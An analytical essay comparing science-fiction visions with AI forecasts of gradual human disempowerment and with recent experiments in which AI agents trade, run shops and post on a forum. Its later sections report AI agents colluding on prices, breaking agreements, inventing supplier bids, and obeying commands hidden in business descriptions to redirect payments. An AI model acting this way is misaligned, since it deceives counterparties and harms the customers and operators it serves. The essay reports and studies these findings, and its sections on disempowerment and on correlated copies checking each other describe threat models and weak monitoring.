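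In his main story, companies buy software that does the work of managers, and companies that don't buy it fall behind. The most automated ones begin to trade mainly with one another. Human banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need to track the trade. The companies also supply people with cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims don't include human survival, their factories are too well defended to shut down. Eventually there is too little farmland, drinking water or oxygen left for humans to survive.

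Critch then retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks automating themselves instead of being left out. Humanity dies in every version. He blames competition to produce more, which exists no matter who automates first. He thinks making every AI care about people would help, but that somebody would probably also have to reduce the competition.

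Telling the story three times is a sensible response to Yudkowsky's warning about fictional evidence, because changing the details helps show which ones matter. A novelist can't easily do this, because readers care which character does what. But Critch also wrote all three endings, so he shows only that he can imagine several routes to the same disaster, not that real competition would lead there by any route.

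His fast version starts with a company releasing free software that negotiates deals by email. Within months, automated organisations built on this software are trading with almost every large company. They give away houses and run news sites that make people feel better about them. In the second year, three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If no factory ran out of resources, one would become about 60 million in ten days. The three organisations avoid a war by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three cones, and each fortifies its own.

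Critch notes in brackets that his story strongly resembles Dick's "Autofac". The resemblance goes beyond the self-copying machinery. In both stories, the factories are no longer under human control but still hand out goods to people, and each network has its own territory. But Dick's factories go to war over a shortage, while Critch's organisations see that danger and make a treaty.

Critch mentions "Autofac" as similar to his stories, but not as a source for them. The earlier work he credits includes Alexander's on the ascended economy, political scientists' research on risks that no single party causes, and the sociologist Charles Perrow's book on industrial accidents. He could have written his stories from that material alone. He also says that his scenario reminded several colleagues of Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", which uses Moloch as a name for systems that everybody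 hates and nobody can stop. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", which is the easiest literary debt to trace in this group of forecasts.

Two other well-known forecasts describe people losing control in a similar way. In "What failure looks like" (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests that institutions will use AI to pursue whatever they can measure, and will slowly lose sight of what people wanted the measurements for. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation, and may stop doing so when AI can supply both. Both forecasts resemble Earth in the middle chapters of *Accelerando*, but they equally resemble Alexander's battery company and many older complaints about bureaucracy and markets, so the resemblance doesn't show which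 of these Christiano or Kulveit had read.

### Named after a story

*The Autofac Era* (2025), a LessWrong post named after "Autofac", forecasts what might happen if nobody builds artificial general intelligence within five years. Its author thinks there is about a 70% chance that nobody will, because researchers don't yet know how to give an AI wants of its own. In this scenario, AI would still automate nearly all mental work within about three years and nearly all physical work a year or two after that.

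The economy would then double every one to three years. A few people would still have jobs, for instance as investors, therapists or judges, and everybody else would live on a basic income that governments paid for by investing in companies. Even people with no other income would be rich by today's standards, but they might feel poor beside trillionaires. This would last for perhaps five to ten years, until somebody did build AGI.

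The author also estimates a roughly 35% chance that a disaster short of human extinction would prevent this future. Multiplying the 70% chance of no AGI by the 65% chance of avoiding such a disaster gives about 46%, so by the post's figures this future is slightly less likely than not.

The forecast's author says that the details of Dick's story don't matter, and borrows little except the name and the picture of factories that supply everyone with goods. The two situations are nearly opposites, because in the forecast only humans want anything and the machines work only when people ask them to. The author says that AI that goes on producing after its customers have gone would be surprisingly similar to Dick's factories, but mentions this only as something that would break the forecast's main assumption.

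The details of Dick's story matter to one of the post's arguments, that governments would have to pay people a basic income because the economy would collapse without consumers. Dick's factories keep going without any paying customers. A story can't prove that a real economy would work this way, but it suggests a possibility that the forecast ought to rule out.

Commenters made the same objection without using the story. One called the argument a common fallacy, because somebody always spends the money. If the rich keep it, companies will build palaces and rockets for them instead of cars and houses for everyone else. This seems correct, and it means a basic income would have to depend on kindness or fear. The author's other argument is that billions of people with nothing could attack the machinery, so the owners would have to keep them content.

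Another commenter doubted that the masses would remain dangerous once the owners had AI weapons. He argued that owners who could either feed an unproductive person or spend the same resources on an arms race would choose the arms race. He and the author agreed that this was their main disagreement. A third commenter brought up Alexander's company with nobody in it. The author replied that when part of an economy serves only itself, people call it a bubble and it bursts, but was unsure what would happen if the whole economy became one.

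Engineers have borrowed the word too. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, another LessWrong post, an Autofac is a metal shed about a metre across that weighs 50 kilograms and is full of robot arms and machine tools. Its designer, who has wanted to build one for 45 years, took the name from the earliest story about such machines. Like the earlier technologists who cited the story, he is interested in machines that copy themselves, and his sense of the word does not involve the war in Dick's story.

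### What twenty AI researchers read

Most evidence about how fiction affects people who work on AI is anecdotal. In *AI & SF?*, McCarty (2022) asked fellow scholars for good studies of the subject and repeated a complaint that hardly any empirical ones existed. He also quoted the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who defined AI as the study of how to make computers behave as they do in films, and suspected that Levesque was serious.

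For *What AI researchers read* (2022), Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers working in the United Kingdom about what they read for pleasure. They found that literature could affect the researchers' choice of field, what they studied, their relationships with colleagues, how they explained their work, and how they thought about ethics and the societies their work might lead to.

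Fiction's effects on research itself were modest. In *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, a summary of the study (Dillon 2022), one researcher recalls that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made his team, which worked on networks, want a cooler interface, though it didn't give them their ideas. Another went into robotics largely because of Isaac Asimov's robot stories. A third said that Agatha Christie had helped her understand how people behave, which was useful for her work on computers that respond to emotion.

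Dillon thinks that stories very rarely inspire inventions directly, and that supposed cases often turn out to be myths. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though he is famous for inventing it in fiction. One of his novels did lead the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to spend six months with scientists at a national laboratory, trying and failing to design a lift into space.

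When the researchers talked about future societies, they mentioned Banks's novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy. One person used the Bloomsbury group, the circle of writers and artists around Virginia Woolf, as a model for a world without work. At one of the country's main AI research centres, two common areas are named after Asimov and Banks, which a researcher there took as a sign that she ought to read them. Dillon worries that a shared reading list can also keep people out, especially if white British and American men wrote most of the books on it.

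Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard called the work a pilot study, and twenty interviews can easily miss an uncommon influence. If one AI researcher in ten had taken an important idea from a novel, a random sample of twenty would include none of them about 12% of the time. The interviews also depend on people knowing what influenced them, and a book someone remembers fondly may have influenced them less than a paper they have forgotten.

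The study offers even less evidence about forecasters. It shows that some AI researchers use Banks's Culture when they imagine how people might live, but not whether they expect many AIs or only one, or whether Banks changed that expectation. Forecasters may also read differently from people who build AI. Bostrom is a philosopher who says he doesn't read science fiction, and Alexander is a psychiatrist. To learn whether novels change forecasts, somebody would have to ask people how likely they think a singleton is, give half of them *Accelerando* to read, and then ask everyone again.

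## The Culture as AI company leaders' picture of the future, 2015 to 2026

Multipolar forecasts seldom mention novels, but several heads of AI companies have named Banks's Culture as the future they hope for. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, xAI, has done so most often. In January 2015 he named two of SpaceX's drone ships, the floating platforms where its rockets land, after ships in the novels, according to *Elon Musk Names SpaceX Drone Ships in Honor of Iain M. Banks* (2015). In June 2018, during a labour dispute, he described himself on Twitter as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Carroll recalls in *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* that a *Guardian* critic asked in response whether Musk had read any of the books.

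Musk later began to use the novels as a forecast. In *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, Royle (2025) reports Musk saying on a podcast that once AI and robots can satisfy every human need, nobody will need money as a "database for labor allocation". Musk named the Culture as the best imagining of such a world. He may well have taken the idea about money from Banks, since the Culture's view is similar. Royle asks who in such a world would get the larger home in the better location, which is the same problem as the concert tickets in *Look to Windward*.

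In February 2026 Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the Culture books were probably "the closest thing" to a future that isn't dystopian. He recommended them again in July, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). The magazine's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, objected that humans have very little agency beside the Minds. Musk answered that they have it "in their small way". When she added that Banks was a socialist, Musk said he wasn't sure he entirely agreed. He is wrong, since Banks himself described the books as depicting "space socialism", according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk met John Collison for a pint. Here's what happened* (2026). The article also quotes Banks in 2012 calling the "greedists" of turbo capitalism "evil and wrong".

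The historian Niall Ferguson wrote a month later that Musk had explicitly acknowledged getting his ideas about AI's impact straight from Banks. Musk doesn't go that far in the exchange about Banks, where he praises the novels as the best envisioning of an AI future that he has read. Elsewhere in the interview, he credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with remarkably accurate predictions. He also says that *Star Wars*, the first film he saw in a cinema, may have had a profound effect on him.

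Musk's views on AI have changed a great deal. Beddoes reminded him that about ten years earlier he had been terrified of AIs that rapidly improve themselves, and had said humans would at best be their pet Labradors. In 2023 he signed a letter asking for a slowdown. Vice noticed that the Culture was run by much the same kind of AI he was warning people about. By 2026 his answer was that Labradors are pretty happy creatures. He had decided that nobody could stop AI and that he might as well enjoy the ride. His admiration for the Culture can't explain why he changed his mind, since he admired it both when he was frightened of AI and when he wasn't.

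### Hassabis, Amodei and a book club

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has consistently praised Banks's Culture series. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, by the literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026), collects his remarks from 2018 to 2023. He called the series brilliant and formative, singled out *Consider Phlebas* and *The Player of Games*, and described the Culture as the best picture of a future after artificial general intelligence. In 2020 he said the novels showed how the universe would look once humanity had built AI and was living alongside it. He acknowledges that the books influenced him but doesn't say how. Like the novels, his description starts after the difficult part, which is making the first AIs kind.

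Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the only one of these leaders to build an argument on a Culture novel. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) ends with *The Player of Games*, in which a Culture citizen visits a cruel empire that chooses its rulers through a complicated game, and beats the emperor at it. MetaFilter's *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024) quotes his view that the Culture's values are a winning strategy because they are "the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force" and tend to pull everyone onto the same side.

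Boucher and McAvan paraphrase this differently, saying that the Culture wins because it uses AI to short-circuit competition and violence. Amodei does think AI can speed up moral progress, but his reason for expecting that progress doesn't depend on AI. He thinks ideas such as fairness and cooperation are hard to argue against and build on one another.

The novel is weaker support for this than Amodei suggests. The Minds manipulate their player into going and send him with a drone that is far more dangerous than it looks. The emperor dies when the drone deflects a shot meant for the player, and his empire falls into chaos. The Culture was also far stronger than the empire from the start. Banks therefore shows decent values winning with overwhelming force behind them, so the novel isn't evidence of how they would do between equals. Amodei also mentions a post by Scott Alexander with the same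 thesis, so he would probably have held this view without Banks.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, picked *The Player of Games* for his "A Year of Books" reading list in 2015, but that doesn't show what he expects from AI. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called Banks "a huge personal favourite" while discussing a planned television series, which Amazon cancelled in 2020.

The evidence that Sam Altman of OpenAI admires Banks is poor, though he often appears in lists of Banks's admirers. Boucher and McAvan name him in their abstract among those who have declared a preference for Banks. In the article, they say only that commentators regularly associate OpenAI's vision with the Culture, and they cite three of those commentators, not Altman.

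### Whether power would stay spread out

None of these leaders seems to have cited the Culture to support the idea that AIs will keep one another in check, although it contains a great many superintelligences.

Musk came closest in 2018. Around the time of his "utopian anarchist" post, he said that socialism versus capitalism wasn't even the right question and that what mattered was avoiding monopolies. *Is Elon Musk an Anarchist?* (Gillis, 2018) responds to this remark. His view was about companies, and Musk didn't attribute it to Banks.

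In a more detailed proposal for rival AI companies, he told The Economist that a company with a much more capable new model should let its competitors test it for a week or two before release. They know what to look for and have every reason to report a problem. If the company ignored a serious danger, the competitors would tell the American or Chinese government. "The competitors can keep each other honest," he said, comparing the scheme to film studios rating their own films. He had also helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

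This is an argument for keeping power spread out, though Musk made it without mentioning the Culture. By his own forecast it wouldn't work for long, because he expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and says that controlling companies won't really matter once AI is in charge. The proposal also assumes that the competitors won't collude. In Excession, the novel Musk's family office is named after, the committee of Minds handling a crisis includes the conspirators.

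Musk relies on the AI's values for the period after humans lose control. He told Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see what becomes of humanity, because people are more interesting than rocks, and that wiping them out would make room for only a few more robots. Banks gave a similar reason, boredom, for why his Minds don't fill the universe with copies of themselves. The similarity is fairly specific, and Musk mentioned the Culture while making this argument, so he may have got the idea from Banks.

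Patel objected that humans want to understand the universe too, but they haven't expanded the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people have at least made protected zones for them. Patel also pointed out that an AI that wanted variety could make a million kinds of robot and leave humans on Earth. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, adds that the Culture is "not an equilibrium", meaning it wouldn't stay as it is, and that it's fairly dystopian even by Musk's standards. Nearly all its humans lead lives that make no difference to anything, and they reliably choose to die.

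Patel then asked why Musk didn't aim for a civilisation in which many different intelligences get along. Musk had named such a civilisation a few minutes earlier, but in reply he changed the subject to how political correctness might drive an AI insane, and to the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Amodei's use of the Culture suggests a future without a lasting balance of power, since he expects good values to bring everyone onto one side. Elsewhere in the essay, he recommends that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI and then share the benefits with countries that join it. If every country eventually joined, the result would resemble the singleton by agreement that Bostrom described. Hassabis talks about humans living alongside AI but doesn't say how many AIs there would be.

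Musk and Hassabis took a goal from the Culture novels, and Musk also took a good deal of vocabulary, including "neural lace", Banks's name for a brain implant. Amodei found in them an illustration of something he believes about values. Forecasters who expect many AIs to balance one another can't cite any of the three as someone who got that view from Banks.

### A ready-made justification

Boucher and McAvan think the novels matter for a different reason. In their account, the leaders of AI companies expect that AI that matches humans will first put many people out of work and upset politics, and that superintelligence will later bring abundance. Anyone who wants to press on needs a reason to think the abundance will make up for the earlier harm. The Culture provides one that is already written, widely admired and pleasant to imagine. Its machines rule well, and the people who live under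 them have nothing to complain about except boredom. Boucher and McAvan call this an ideological "readymade".

Boucher and McAvan also argue that the novels excuse harsh methods. The Culture has a secret service, Special Circumstances, that lies, sabotages and kills to make other societies less cruel. They compare this to the "state of exception" of the German jurist Carl Schmitt, in which a ruler suspends the normal rules in an emergency. Banks treated these methods with irony and let readers feel uneasy about them. Someone who missed the irony could conclude that manipulating people is fine if the results are good enough.

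The first half of the argument has held up well. Five months after the article came out, Beddoes asked Musk how people who lost their jobs would live, and warned him that he might be heading for a revolution. Musk admitted it would be "a bumpy road", recalled that "computer" used to be a job title, and recommended the Culture novels. Beddoes answered that she was willing to agree on where we might end up, but was worried about how we would get there.

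There is much less evidence for the second half. Boucher and McAvan quote no company leader who mentions Special Circumstances, let alone one who uses it to justify harsh action. Their main evidence is the name of Musk's family office, Excession. In the novel *Excession*, a mysterious sphere is far beyond the Minds that try to exploit it. Boucher and McAvan infer that Musk sees himself as a superior intellect who manipulates both AIs and politicians for a goal only he can see. The office's name is weak evidence for that, especially since Musk also named a landing platform after a Culture ship, *Of Course I Still Love You*.

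They write that science fiction's influence on the industry's politics shouldn't be seen as "strictly determinative", and they don't think the companies are trying to turn novels into fact. They even expect the interest in left-wing science fiction to pass. On this view, the industry's beliefs came first, and Banks gives its leaders an attractive way to express them. If so, a company whose head never mentions Banks should behave much like the others. OpenAI is a rough test, because it is mostly other people who connect Altman with the Culture. His company pursues the same technology, and he too speaks of abundance.

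### The Torment Nexus

In November 2023, Charles Stross gave a talk in Stuttgart called "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus". The title comes from a joke in which a novelist invents the Torment Nexus as a warning, and a technology company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. Stross thinks the joke describes Silicon Valley worryingly well. He argues that the billionaires have mistaken cautionary tales for plans, and that everyone else has no control over where they are taken.

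Stross gave the talk shortly after the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the prime minister interviewed Musk on stage. In a passage reproduced in *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), he says that the summit's whole agenda seemed to come from stories by popular entertainers like himself. He thinks very rich people are influencing government policy with "half-remembered fictions they read in their teens".

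The joke doesn't fit the Culture, which Banks meant as a place worth living in. Boucher and McAvan's list of the writers Stross names includes Robert Heinlein, Isaac Asimov and Neal Stephenson, but not Banks. In *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, Walter (2026) also accepts that the Culture is the utopia Musk says he is building, but he thinks Musk's class prevents him from seeing something else in it.

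Stross also complains that writers invent thought experiments for fun and to earn a living, so their assumptions about how to organise a society can be cranky. This applies to hopeful novels as much as to warnings. Banks could give his Minds good intentions by writing them that way, but someone who plans to build a Mind has to find out how to give it good intentions.

The Adam Smith Institute's *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* defends the admirers. A critic had argued that Musk can't have understood Banks, a socialist who hated extreme wealth. The institute, a free-market think tank, replies that both Musk and Bezos understand the subject better than the critic does. This argument has some merit. Musk evidently knows the series, since in 2019 he advised people to read *The Player of Games* and *Surface Detail* before *Excession*. He also accepts its least flattering feature,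 that humans aren't in charge. And a reader can share Banks's hope for a world of plenty without sharing his politics, even though Banks said he pretty much despised American libertarianism.

Ownership is harder to set aside, because nobody in the Culture owns the factories and its citizens don't depend on anyone's generosity for what the factories make. In *The billionaire who did away with money*, Bellofiore and Vertova (2026) complain that Musk "takes the Minds and leaves the Culture". They think he confuses the ability to produce something with people's right to it, and point out that some people starve even though the world already grows enough food for everyone. When Beddoes asked Musk whether he would sell his robots or keep them and sell what they made, he replied that it would be vain to imagine he could control an AI far cleverer than himself. That may be true in 2036, but she was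 also asking about the years before then, when somebody will own the robots. Musk holds more than 80% of the voting shares in SpaceX, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

Banks also says little about those years and doesn't explain how the Culture got from property and wages to plenty for everyone. An admirer who owns an AI company can suppose that his company will bring about such a change, because the novels' history of the Culture isn't detailed enough to rule it out.

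## How trading AI agents compare with the novels, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, companies have let AI agents haggle over second-hand goods, manage shops and run their own social network, mostly as experiments. The results can be compared with four things the novels describe: software that trades on its own account, companies that run without people, machine societies with their own customs, and an economy too fast for humans to join.

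### Nineteen ping-pong balls

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which 69 employees let the company's AI, Claude, sell their unwanted belongings to one another. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised and bargained on Slack, a workplace chat program, and nobody could step in once trading had begun. In a week they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. The employees then met to swap the goods.

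The agents traded other people's property on their behalf, with one partial exception. An employee called Mikaela told her agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf, but Claude had no money and could do little if somebody threw them away. In *Accelerando*, by contrast, Stross's uploaded lobsters get a contract of employment, and Manfred Macx's companies own one another.

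Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging any goods. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference.

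People with the weaker agent hardly noticed. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 on average and Opus's at 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed versions, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. If they had chosen at random, a result at least this favorable to Opus would have occurred about 17% of the time.

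*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, suggests giving everybody's agent the same budget and auctioning scarce resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought a division was fair if nobody would rather have someone else's share. The paper raises the concern that stronger agents might still bid more cleverly. Everyone in Project Deal started with the same $100, and the stronger agents did come out ahead. Dworkin's test might not catch this, because people who don't know they missed a better deal have no reason to prefer someone else's share.

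### A shop with an AI owner

In spring 2025, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Under its instructions, it owned the business and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist.

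For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better records, and added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, perhaps in spite of the chief executive. Cash cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more.

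People still stacked the shelves and had to approve every purchase. They also kept the business legal. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

Andon Labs, which built the shop with Anthropic, then signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna chose the stock, which includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and hired the staff. Luna had made sales but no profit, and had fired a worker only after somebody reminded it of its own rules. SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026) adds that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find a worker at the last minute.

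Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. It passed a Swedish labour inspection, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. But Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

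Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, says that no human makes the decisions in these businesses. That may be nearly true of daily decisions, but Andon Labs signed the lease for Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, supplied the money and employs the workers. It guarantees their pay so that nobody's living depends on an AI's judgement alone. The shop's website nevertheless describes it as "AI-owned" and quotes Luna as its owner, and Luna told Sherwood News the same thing.

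Luna's title therefore gives it no rights. If Andon Labs cancelled the card, Luna couldn't sue. Manfred's programs own things through their own companies, while Luna works as a manager in a company that people own. Today's shops are much further from *Accelerando* in law than in daily business, though this could change, since Anthropic thinks the law for AIs that make deals on people's behalf doesn't exist yet.

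### Customs on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, though humans can watch. The forum grew out of OpenClaw, free software for running a personal AI assistant. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. On those figures, at least about 1.3 million agents had never started a discussion.

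The best evidence of machine customs comes from *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 148,000 agents over the first month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, came to follow the norms of particular communities, and enforced those norms even across community boundaries.

Some of this may just be imitation. A language model normally reads a discussion before adding to it and tends to match what it reads. It also learned to write partly from forums where people do the same. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the posting is social or just an "as-if performance". One test would be to move agents to a community with different habits, wipe their record of the old one, and see whether they kept any of the old customs.

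Most posts also got very little attention. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of the upvotes. The average post in that group therefore got about 260 times as many upvotes as the average post outside it.

It's also hard to know who wrote the posts, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a network with no human users. Agents identify themselves with an API key, a kind of password for programs, and the security firm Wiz reported that a Moltbook database had exposed millions of keys. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites that report, whose title describes Moltbook as a network "Any Human Can Control". Rajaniemi anticipated this problem in his fiction, where societies don't trust keys that a thief can copy.

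*Form Without Function* also cites a Reuters report that Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, about six weeks after it opened. Meta was a company buying a society of machines, whereas in *Accelerando* companies turn into one.

### Whoever answers first

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a simulated market in which each customer has an AI agent that shops for them and each business has one that sells for it. In the larger version, 100 customers dealt with 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as certain dishes and live music, and an order missing even one of them was worth nothing. The customer's score was the value of the order minus the price paid. Customers' agents had to ask businesses about details that the search results left out.

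When the researchers gave each shopping agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total score. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from three results to a hundred cut customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Agents tended to accept the first offer they received. They did so between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4.1 spread its choices most evenly, but when it hired contractors it still took the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%. A contractor who moved from third to first could therefore get 4.5 times as much work without changing their price or quality.

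A restaurant owner who answers messages between customers would lose nearly every order in such a market. Stross's companies shut out the courts by trading songs every fifty milliseconds, but here a delay of seconds could be enough to shut out a seller. The cause is easier to remove than a difference in thinking speed, because a market could collect offers for ten minutes and then show them all at once. The experiment used models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at waiting.

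Tomašev and colleagues expect strong pressure in the other direction. If faster bargaining gets better deals, people will want faster agents, which could lead to "high-frequency negotiation", named after the high-frequency trading already done on stock exchanges. Trading programs probably caused the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock prices suddenly collapsed.

How much such a crash would hurt people depends on how closely the agents' economy is connected to theirs, which Tomašev and colleagues call its permeability. They think the world is heading for a very permeable agent economy that emerges by accident rather than by design. A separate currency for agents could provide some insulation, but no single company can make the whole system less permeable, and a completely sealed economy would be useless because its agents couldn't buy anything for people. The border between Stross's humans on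 Saturn and Economics 2.0 is also very permeable, since no law stops the humans from signing contracts with anyone in it.

So far, agents lose much of their speed when they deal with physical goods. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* sent requests to an Andon Labs agent called Vendo. Lichtenberg reports that it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before, and the goods only just arrived in time.

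### Copies of a few models

Most of the agents in these experiments are copies of a few models owned by a few companies. Suppose one of those companies set 950 copies of its model to search DNA databases for new enzymes. All 950 would be the same model, working for the company that made it, whereas 950 machine minds in a novel by Banks or Stross would probably be separate characters with different histories and plans.

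Copies are very useful for dividing up a search, since each can take a different part of the database, but much less useful for checking one another. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging those of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. If the correlation were 0.1, an invented figure, 950 agents would be equivalent to about ten independent judges, and so would a million.

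Anthropic saw a small case of this in its shop. Seymour Cash was supposed to correct Claudius's mistakes but shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic points out that both ran on the same underlying model. The two agents sometimes chatted all night, congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence". In its report on the first phase, Anthropic had already warned that agents based on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons. Two agents in one shop can't show how common this would be across an economy.

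Having several AI companies helps only if their models have different weaknesses. In the Microsoft market, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba all favoured the first offer. They varied much more in how easily a dishonest business could fool them. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses invent awards or hide commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all of this, while hidden commands often made GPT-4o send every payment to the dishonest business. In a market that used both models, such a business would therefore fool only some customers' agents.

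Rival models can also work together against their customers. In July 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models could email one another, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they soon began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and then sold below it.

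It finished first with about $7,400, just ahead of Claude's $7,000, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Claude broke agreements too, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says Claude invented bids from suppliers. The $11,182 that some reports give for Claude in this contest seems to be its average from a separate test without rivals. The models came from three companies but still fixed prices, and nothing forced them to keep their agreements.

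Models from the same company also differ in their tendency to collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models had. If training caused this difference, a company could make every copy of its agents more or less honest with a single update.

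These contests don't show whether agents cooperate better with copies of themselves, as le Flambeur could with a true copy in Rajaniemi's Dilemma Prison. An experimenter could test this by telling some agents that a rival runs on the same model and others that it doesn't, then comparing how often each group keeps its agreements.

Today's agents resemble Rajaniemi's Sobornost, where a few Founders have billions of copies, more than any other society in these novels. AI companies train their models to be helpful, much as the Founders edit their workers to be loyal, but the training is far less precise. The Founders mostly copy themselves and keep the copies for their own use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models' services to anyone who pays, including people who are bargaining with one another. In Project Deal, Claude represented both the buyer and the seller in every sale, which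 would make most people uneasy if a lawyer did it.

### What readers recognised

Several readers in the Hacker News discussion of May 2026 thought the opening chapters of *Accelerando* were coming true. Their comparison of Manfred's glasses to AI agents is sound, since OpenClaw can do much of the same research and errands. Their comparison of his collapse to people losing skills, such as navigating with a paper map, is weaker because Manfred loses much more than a skill.

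A pun on Claude is enough to explain the claws of OpenClaw's lobster mascot, since the software was first named Clawdbot. Some people had wondered whether the mascot came from Stross's story "Lobsters".

One reader expected companies to sue one another many times a second, with AI courts delivering verdicts in milliseconds. But in the novel, the flood of lawsuits against Manfred works because human courts are slow. Others replied that judges can punish people who file frivolous cases. But the tactic already works outside the courts. Another reader recalled that Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, stopped requiring customers to use private arbitration after lawyers threatened it with so many separate claims that the fees alone would have been ruinous. Human lawyers made that threat, and AI can make each claim much cheaper to write.

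A reader replying to Stross's account, cstross, praised the novel for its serious treatment of delays. Microsoft's experiment supports that treatment, since offers that arrived slightly late usually lost.

Another reader thought that a Google system for letting AI agents buy from shops looked like a first step towards Economics 2.0. In both, software deals with software, but Stross's characters have to give up their human minds to take part, whereas Anthropic's employees had to spend a few minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell.
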